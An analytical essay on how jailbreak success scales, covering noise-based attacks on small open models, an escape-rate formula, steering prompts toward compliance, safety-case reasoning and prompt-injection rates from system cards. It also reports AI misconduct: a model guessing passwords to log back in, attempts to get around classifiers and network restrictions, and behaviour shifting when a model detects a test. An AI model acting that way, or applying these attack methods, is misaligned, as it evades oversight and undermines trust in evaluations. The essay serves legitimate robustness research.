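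Tests with speech show that small changes to a request can sharply lower a variant's success rate. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, altered recordings that had succeeded once worked again 15% of the time on average, though the median was about 2%. Speeding up the spoken request by 10% before applying the same alterations cut the average success rate by a factor of ten. Adding "please" at the start and "thanks" at the end cut it to 2.5%. Using a new copy that sounded identical, but differed slightly in most of its digital values, lowered it from 14.6% to 9.7%.

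Selection explains part of these drops, because almost any change to an unusually strong variant will make it more ordinary. The drops still show that small changes can matter a great deal. But most of these recordings were already unlikely to succeed, and the changes made success even less likely. A step-like boundary would require a shift from near-certain compliance to near-certain refusal.

### Requests without any alteration

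Ordinary refusals look stable when a tester repeats each request only a few times. Larsen (*The Instability of Safety*, 2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge sorted the answers into refusal, partial help and full compliance. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of requests got the same verdict all 20 times. Across the five runs at temperature 0, the verdict changed on 5% to 12% of requests, partly because of small differences in hardware arithmetic and partly because the judge was inconsistent. At temperature 1, it changed on 12% to 24%.

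Most of the stable requests were stable refusals, but five runs are too few to reliably detect a small chance of a harmful answer. A request with a 1% chance of a harmful answer will produce none in five runs 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues drew much larger samples and found many such failures on Llama-3.1-8B. The most unstable requests in Larsen's test were for copyrighted text, where it is less clear that a model should refuse.

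Deliberately designed jailbreaks often give more consistent results. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) reports that, with the other attack methods it compared, all 20 runs of a prompt typically produced the same kind of response. Such prompts might lie beyond a sharp boundary or far along a gradual slope.

Some prompts succeed at intermediate rates. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) sampled 20 answers per prompt and looked for prompts that succeeded at least 90% of the time. Only 151 of 3,212 prompts did so on all twelve models. When a prompt reached 90% on one of two closely matched models but not the other, its success rate on the other was usually somewhat lower rather than close to zero. A strict cut-off can therefore make a modest difference in success rate look like an all-or-nothing change.

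### An experiment with two budgets

The 2024 resampling tests started from variants that had already succeeded. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli avoided this selection by drawing N variants of each request at random and sampling a large number, M, of completions from each variant, whether or not any succeeded.

The attack is the same random noise that Biroli used to test the forecasting laws. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B again got 400 requests, with 100 variants each and 300 completions per variant. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B got 100 requests, with 40 variants each and 32 completions per variant. A fifth model, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B before its training as a chat assistant, got 100 requests, with 40 variants each and 20 completions per variant.

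Biroli describes the results with a formula borrowed from physics. A particle trapped in a valley can escape if random heat carries it over the surrounding ridge. It escapes more rarely when the ridge is higher or the temperature lower. If the only way to the ridge is a narrow path, escape is also rare because the particle seldom finds the path, and heat does not make the path wider. In the formula, a refusal is the valley, a harmful answer is an escape, and the chance that one completion of a given variant is harmful is

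p = e^(−α − η/T),

with a maximum of 1. Here T is the sampling temperature. The term α stands for the narrow path. It belongs to the request and is the same for all its variants. The term η is the height of the ridge, which differs from variant to variant.

Because η can't be negative, no variant of a request can have a success rate above e^(−α), the request's ceiling. If α is 2, the ceiling is 13.5%. At temperature 1, a variant with η = 1 then succeeds 5% of the time, and one with η = 5 succeeds 0.09%.

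### How unequal are the variants?

Biroli assumes that the ridge heights of a request follow an exponential distribution, so the share of variants with a ridge higher than h is e^(−βh). A large β means that high ridges are rare. A variant's success rate is below x when its ridge is higher than T·ln(ceiling/x). Putting this height into the exponential gives the share of variants with a success rate below x:

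(x/ceiling)^(βT).

If βT is 1, the variants' success rates are spread evenly between zero and the ceiling. If βT is 10, half of the variants have success rates within 7% of the ceiling. If βT is 0.1, half have success rates below a thousandth of the ceiling, and a small minority account for most of the successes.

The step-like picture holds only if βT is small and the ceiling is near 100%. If βT is small and the ceiling is low, the variants differ enormously, but none of them works reliably.

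Biroli estimated typical values of α and β for each model. At temperature 1, they imply these success rates for the variants of a typical request:

| Model | Ceiling | Average variant | Median variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 1.3% | 0.04% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 5% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base version | 57% | 50% | 52% |

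Gemma is close to the gradual extreme, because its median variant succeeds almost as often as its best. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best variants succeed about 270 times as often as the median one, but they still fail most of the time. Llama is the closest to step-like, because its variants' success rates differ widely and the strongest succeed more than half the time. Over all Llama requests, the formula gives certain success for 6.8% of variants, compared with less than 1% on the Qwen models and none on Gemma.

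For a typical Llama request, the fitted values give a 45% chance that ten completions all fail if each comes from a different variant, and a 74% chance if they all come from the same one. For Gemma, the chances are 61% and 63%, so using different variants makes little difference.

Comparing the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B gives some evidence on whether ordinary training creates steps, which planted triggers could not show. On the base version, nearly every variant of a typical request succeeds about half the time. After chat training, most variants almost never succeed and a few succeed about one time in ten. In this family, ordinary training made the variants far more unequal, but no variant came close to always succeeding on a typical request. Chat training teaches more than refusal, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of safety training.

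The formula fits well with only five numbers for a whole model. It predicted success for combinations of up to 100 variants and 100 completions with an average error of 3.6 percentage points. Fitting two numbers separately to each of 400 requests reduced the error only to 3.4 points. When Biroli fitted the five numbers to half of the requests and predicted the other half, the average error ranged from 1.3 to 3.6 points, depending on the model and judge.

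A good fit supports the estimated spread of success rates but not necessarily the physics behind it, because other distributions with a similar spread might fit equally well. Biroli found the ceiling too hard to estimate directly, since it depends on the single best variant, and instead used a softer limit that some variants can exceed.

### Changing the temperature

If α stays fixed and only the ridge term depends on temperature, Biroli can also use the formula to predict a variant's success rate at other temperatures from its rate at temperature 1. For example, the variant with α = 2 and η = 1 succeeds 5% of the time at temperature 1. Its rate should fall to e^(−4), or 1.8%, at temperature 0.5 and rise to 6.9% at temperature 1.5. If α also scaled with temperature, the predictions would be 0.25% and 13.5%.

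Biroli tested this on Qwen2.5-3B with 100 requests, using the same variants at temperatures of 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5. Errors were about four to seven times smaller in the version with α fixed than in the one where both terms scale. The fitted values of α and β also stayed nearly constant.

A lower temperature makes the variants more unequal, because the spread depends on β multiplied by T. For a typical request on this model, halving the temperature lowers the median variant from 3% to about 0.5%, while the ceiling stays at 16%.

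However, the formula can't hold all the way to temperature 0. As T approaches 0, η/T grows without limit, so every variant with a ridge of any height should always fail. But Hughes and colleagues found variants that nearly always succeeded at temperature 0, as greedy decoding would produce whenever compliance is the most likely path. They tested other models and another kind of alteration, but the conflict is a reason to trust the formula only in the range Biroli measured.

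### Reading the odds from the prompt

If a variant's success rate depends on its own ridge, the model's internal activity might contain some trace of it before the answer begins. Biroli recorded this activity in Qwen2.5-3B at the last token of each altered prompt. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the recorded values, predicted whether the variant would succeed more or less often than other variants of the same request. On requests it had not seen, the probe explained 69% of the variation in the logarithm of the success rate.

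Similar probes explained 70% of the variation on Qwen2.5-7B and 76% on Llama, but only 19% on Gemma. Gemma's variants differ so little that most of the measured variation came from chance in the 32 completions, so even a perfect probe could have explained only about 44%. In all five models, a probe that read the input before the first layer explained nothing, and the signal was strongest at 80% to 95% of the model's depth.

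*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) supports the idea that whether the model will refuse is largely determined by the end of the prompt. On seven models, a linear readout of the last prompt token was used to predict whether the greedy answer would be a refusal. Given one prompt that the model would refuse and one that it would answer, the readout ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. But a greedy answer only shows which side of the boundary a prompt is on. Biroli's probe predicts how likely a harmful answer is, so it is more informative about how gradual the change is.

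The probe's result is a correlation, so Biroli also changed the noise itself, using 120 variants of 30 requests on Qwen2.5-3B. Each step shifted the noise in the direction the probe associated with harmful answers, or in the opposite one, without changing the overall amount of noise.

| Shift in the noise | Harmful answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|
| 4 steps towards refusal | 1.3% |
| 2 steps towards refusal | 1.2% |
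| 1 step towards refusal | 2.2% |
| None | 5.6% |
| 1 step towards compliance | 16.4% |
| 2 steps towards compliance | 23.8% |
| 4 steps towards compliance | 38.1% |

Shifts of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect. This experiment comes closest of all to showing a refusal weaken gradually as the input changes. But its results are averages over 120 variants, so a few of them could have switched abruptly at each step. Biroli also chose variants whose success rates were already between 1.7% and 50%, which left out any that always or never succeeded.

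### How much depends on the noise and the judge

A model's boundary can be more or less sharp depending on the noise strength. When Biroli doubled the noise strength on Qwen2.5-3B in several stages, the median request's success rate rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, then 2.9%, then 4.5%. Still stronger noise did not raise it further, because the answers began to lose coherence. Llama changed far more abruptly, with a median success rate of zero at a noise strength of 0.013 and 18% at 0.017. A developer who tested Llama only at the lower strength would have had little warning of this increase.

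Biroli also tried random text changes on Qwen2.5-3B, which made the variants more unequal than the main noise setting did. For a typical request, the fitted values gave a ceiling of about 10% and a median variant of about 0.2%. Biroli did not try paraphrases, which change the wording of a request much more.

The estimates also depend on what counts as harmful. The figures in the table of five models come from the Granite judge, and Biroli's audit found that most of the answers it flagged were harmless. When the stricter HarmBench classifier judged the same answers from Qwen2.5-3B, the typical ceiling dropped from 16% to 0.9%. The variants remained very unequal, but even the best ones almost always failed. Biroli used HarmBench only on the two Qwen chat models, so the contrast between Llama and Gemma is based on Granite alone.

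The small number of completions also weakens the Llama and Gemma results. A variant with a 1% success rate has about a 72% chance of producing no harmful answer in 32 completions, so the estimated success rates of weak variants depend heavily on the assumed formula.

All five models are open and have between 3 and 9 billion parameters. Biroli lacked the computing power to repeat the experiment on leading proprietary models, whose terms of service also forbid it. The nearest equivalent for such models is the resampling by Hughes and colleagues, but developers have since replaced the models tested.

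## What the curves can support in a safety case

A safety case can tolerate abrupt individual failures if other conditions hold. Metal parts under repeated load, such as railway axles and aircraft wings, can break without visible warning after years of normal service, because each cycle of loading lengthens a tiny crack until it reaches a critical size. Engineers can still design safely against this process, called fatigue, because they know how the breaks are distributed across many parts.

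### Sudden breaks and planned lifetimes

To study fatigue, engineers repeatedly load many specimens of the same metal until each one breaks, then repeat the test at other loads. Each specimen breaks suddenly, but the typical number of cycles before a break falls smoothly as the load rises, often close to a power law. The number of cycles also varies in a regular way among specimens under the same load.

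Suppose half of the specimens break within a million cycles, and their lifetimes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of two. Then about 1 in 740 breaks within 125,000 cycles. An airline that retires every part after 125,000 cycles accepts that risk without knowing which parts will break.

This calculation depends on four conditions: engineers know the load and can record it in service; the specimens come from the same population as the parts in use; nobody is trying to find and break the weakest part; and one break has limited consequences, usually because other parts can carry the load.

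The last condition was not met in 1988, when an Aloha Airlines jet lost part of its fuselage in flight. Small cracks at many points, each of which might have been acceptable alone, had linked up and removed the backup that the design relied on.

### A load that a provider can limit

Jailbreak curves nearly meet the first condition because attempts and shots are countable. A company that hosts a model can cap prompt length, count suspicious requests and ban accounts.

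Suppose a model's average success rate follows −log(ASR) = 7·N^(−0.25). Attackers then succeed on 3% of requests after 16 attempts and on 10% after 81. A provider that can tolerate 10% might block users after 16 attempts at a request, which leaves a fivefold safety margin. But an attacker with five accounts gets 80 attempts, which uses up almost all of that margin. The provider also has to recognise reworded versions of a request as the same request.

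If an attacker can keep repeating a request, any per-attempt success rate above zero will eventually produce a harmful answer. The safety margin therefore depends on the provider's ability to stop the attempts, and nobody can do that once an attacker has downloaded the model's weights.

### The strength of each attempt

A fatigue test specifies the load in each cycle as well as the number of cycles. Jailbreak attempts also differ in strength. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured this difference by having language models attack one another. They fine-tuned 22 open models not to refuse to act as attackers, then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs using four known attack methods, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests.

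The team measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker answers a share a of the questions correctly and the target a share t, the capability gap is

gap = log[a/(1 − a)] − log[t/(1 − t)].

For most targets, the log-odds of a successful attack rose in a straight line with this gap, so the success rate itself followed an S-shaped curve. The median line across targets was

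log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

For a target that scores 80%, the line gives these success rates:

| Attacker's score | Capability gap | Requests broken within 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | −0.90 | 9% |
| 70% | −0.54 | 15% |
| 80% | 0 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 65% |

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%, so the last three rows assume that the line also holds for stronger attackers. If it does, the same 25 attempts can be a mild test or a severe one, depending on the attacker. A margin measured in attempts can also shrink when a better attacker becomes available, even if the model hasn't changed. Panfilov and colleagues recommend testing deployed models again whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

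MMLU-Pro only roughly measures skill at attacking. Attack success correlated more strongly with scores on the social science parts of the test than with scores on the science and engineering parts, which suggests that persuasion matters. A small model trained specifically to write jailbreaks could also be far more dangerous than its score implies.

The team also predicted that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them in capability. That prediction depends on a second relationship, that more capable targets are harder to break. Capability accounted for 83% of the variation in how vulnerable targets were, but only after the team excluded four early Llama models that resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted.

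Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, found a much weaker link, with capability scores explaining only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance. Davies, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, attributed the improvements in safety to engineering investment. The two results are compatible on the point that matters most for a margin, since Davies compared target models and did not dispute that stronger attackers do better against a given target. But a developer can't assume that a more capable model will resist attacks better.

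### Attacks and settings that the tests left out

Fatigue tests are useful because the specimens resemble the parts in service. For language models, Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release, which works if future queries resemble past ones. Attackers make that resemblance less likely because they abandon methods that fail and share those that succeed. Attackers who adapt to a model's answers also generally do better than random sampling.

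The setting can matter as much as the attack. The technology news site VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document in which the developer describes its tests of the model. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts at prompt injection failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A safety margin based on the coding test would not have held for the graphical interface.

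Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, includes similar comparisons for several models. These are the shares of adaptive injection attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting and had no additional safeguards:

| Setting | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.0% | 0.45% | 0.31% | 0.56% |
| Computer use | 7.1% | 0.82% | 2.3% | 0.54% |
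| Web browsing | 31.5% | 29.7% | 0.93% | 3.7% |

Mythos 5 was slightly more robust than Opus 5 in coding, but in web browsing, attacks succeeded eight times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 5. The three tests used different scenarios and attackers, so a change from one row to the next isn't due to the setting alone. The change in which model is more robust is harder to dismiss, because it comes from comparing the models within each row.

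Even a perfect result leaves some uncertainty. When Anthropic turned on its strongest browser safeguards, which check both incoming material and the model's actions, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. If the scenarios were a random sample of those in real use, this result would show with 95% confidence that at most about 2.3% of real scenarios can be broken within ten attempts, but an attacker who can choose the scenario may look for the ones that can.

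### A trigger that random attempts would miss

The tests above can find failures that an attacker could reach by luck or by gradual improvement. Luck and gradual improvement may both fail to uncover a planted trigger, like those in the sleeper agent experiments.

Suppose a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains one specific string of five tokens, and its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000^5 possible strings, or about 3 × 10^23, so a tester who tries 10,000 of them at random has about a 3 in 10^20 chance of finding the trigger. At a billion random tries per second, the search would take about 10 million years on average.

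A model with this trigger would therefore produce the same best-of-N curve as an otherwise identical model without it, even though whoever planted the trigger needs only one attempt to succeed. Extending the curve wouldn't help, because the trigger adds far too little to the per-attempt success rate to affect any forecast.

The calculation assumes that the model responds only to the exact string. If any one of the five tokens were enough, as with some looser triggers in earlier experiments, a random five-token string would set off the behaviour about once in 2,000 draws, so a tester would see about five failures in 10,000 attempts. Random testing can therefore rule out some loose triggers, but it provides almost no evidence about exact ones.

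### Measuring attempts and hours

Despite these limits, developers and governments increasingly report how much effort an attack takes. In late 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave the success rate of prompt injection after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark from Gray Swan. The Decoder reported rates as high as 92% for rival models, while the highest for Opus 4.5 was 63%.

By mid-2026, Anthropic had retired that benchmark because its models scored too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish releases. The replacement uses 1,130 attacks from a public competition, selected because they worked on several models. It reports the attack success rate after 1, 10 and 15 attempts. After 15 attempts, the rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark.

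Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also runs the adaptive tests. It describes those tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, who gets many attempts and can practise on the test scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up the model, and they risk detection with every attempt. This is a reasonable argument that the tests are harder on the model than real attacks are. But the attacker in the coding test had practised on earlier models, not on Opus 5, so an attacker who targeted Opus 5 directly might do better. A public contest to attack Opus 5 was still in preparation when the card appeared.

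Anthropic also uses the term in its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, where it reports choosing a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" in cybersecurity while it works on its classifiers' false alarms. This seems to mean that the classifiers block more borderline requests than they need to, which may well make attacks harder. However, this margin isn't a measured distance between the expected load and the point of failure.

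The UK AI Security Institute measures effort in hours of expert work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to Davies, the time rose from about 10 minutes to 7 hours. He also reported that biological misuse took 5 hours to unlock, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

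Counting expert hours captures some of what counting attempts misses, since experts can change methods, learn from refusals and combine tricks. But the result depends on who the experts are. Davies reported that the institute had broken every system it had tested as of December 2025, so the figures show how long a system delays attackers, not that it can stop them. The 2026 leaderboard lists no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that the delay has grown for the best-defended models.

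### From hours of effort to a level of risk

A delay matters for safety only if it changes what attackers do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that the model cannot help with serious harm. Once the model can do so, the developer has to argue that safeguards prevent people from using that ability.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind for a hypothetical chatbot. It considers novices who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who would need more than two weeks to attempt large-scale harm. The developer first pays a red team, testers who play the attackers, to get the chatbot to answer a representative set of harmful requests. This produces a curve for each tester of requests fulfilled against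 time spent.

The developer then combines the curves and extends them. If an attacker would make Q requests per day without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. Getting past the safeguards takes a further E(r) days, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success after

r/Q + E(r)

days instead of r/Q. The expected harm is

a·D·∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of attackers, D is the damage from one success, p(t) is the chance of success after t days, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to continue. The developer subtracts the harm expected without the chatbot, and what remains is the risk that the chatbot adds.

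Suppose a project succeeds once the model has answered 200 requests, and an attacker can make 10 requests per day without safeguards. The project then takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds half a day per request, the project takes 120 days. If 40% of attackers would persist for 20 days but only 2% would persist for 120, the safeguards prevent 95% of the successes.

This calculation doesn't require individual refusals to weaken gradually. A tester might spend days without success and then find a universal jailbreak that unlocks every request, so that tester's curve would jump in a single step. The developer could still use the average over many testers to estimate how long such a search usually takes, just as engineers use fatigue tests to estimate the lifetimes of parts that snap.

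The greater difficulty is that language model failures are not independent. Each metal part has its own flaws, but all copies of a model have the same weights, so a universal jailbreak posted online works for everyone. In the example, such a jailbreak would eliminate the extra 100 days for all attackers at once.

Clymer and colleagues address this by limiting the consequences. The red team keeps searching for jailbreaks after release, and the developer commits to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month of learning that risk is approaching the threshold. In one of their simulations, a universal jailbreak appears suddenly. Attackers still need time to carry out their plans, so risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, and a one-month response is fast enough.

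The case depends heavily on that slow path to harm. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm, and that a month may be far too long for some threats. They call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and recommend continuous testing partly because the effort curves are difficult to extend. Forecast errors like those of the published methods would be another reason to keep testing.

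### Misuse and the model's own behaviour

A developer can reasonably use effort-based measures to support a limited claim, such as that novices using a hosted model are unlikely to cause a specific kind of slow-moving harm, given certain safeguards and a commitment to respond. The UK AI Security Institute promotes this use, in which red teams measure how much the safeguards slow attackers down and a risk model uses the delay to estimate harm.

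Whether a model will itself do something harmful is a different question, and the example safety case does not use its effort curves to answer it. Clymer and colleagues need to show that the model behaves in use as it did in testing. They consider three reasons why it might not, and dismiss each with a separate argument:

- Misaligned behaviour might be too rare to appear in tests. They argue that the chatbot can't cause large-scale harm without human help, and that such behaviour is unlikely to coincide with a jailbreak aimed at the harm in question.
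- Someone might have poisoned the training data. They argue that nobody able to do this would want to help novices cause this kind of harm.
- The model might fake good behaviour during tests. They argue that it is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help these attackers, and that language models did not seem able to fake well enough to survive safety testing.

These arguments are plausible for a novice using a chatbot, but they don't transfer easily to a model that runs code and acts with little supervision. Developers also need to recheck the claim that the model cannot cause large-scale harm on its own each time they build a more capable one.

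Anthropic also separates the two questions, reporting resistance to prompt injection in one chapter of its Opus 5 system card and the model's own conduct in another. The second chapter draws on simulated scenarios, readings of the model's internal activity and a review of 15% of the transcripts from reinforcement learning. Both chapters are necessary, because Opus 5 resisted injections better than any other model on the new benchmark, yet an early version that had been accidentally logged out of a service tried, without any attacker asking it to, to get back in by guessing common passwords.

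Developers can also measure the rate of rare misconduct of this kind. In internal use, Anthropic found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A developer could estimate the number of future incidents by multiplying such a rate by the expected number of completions. At a billion completions, a rate of 0.01% would mean 100,000 incidents. But the estimate is valid only if the model's future tasks resemble the monitored ones and the model acts the same way when it isn't monitored.

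The second assumption is in doubt. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) examined the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, internal readings suggested that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, tests will underestimate how often it misbehaves, however many times the developer repeats them.

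Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls unknown, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere "very unlikely". For severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts, it makes the more cautious claim that the expected harm is low, relying partly on monitoring and restricted access to contain the damage. Its listed limitations include that such misalignment may be harder to find than expected and that models' tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.
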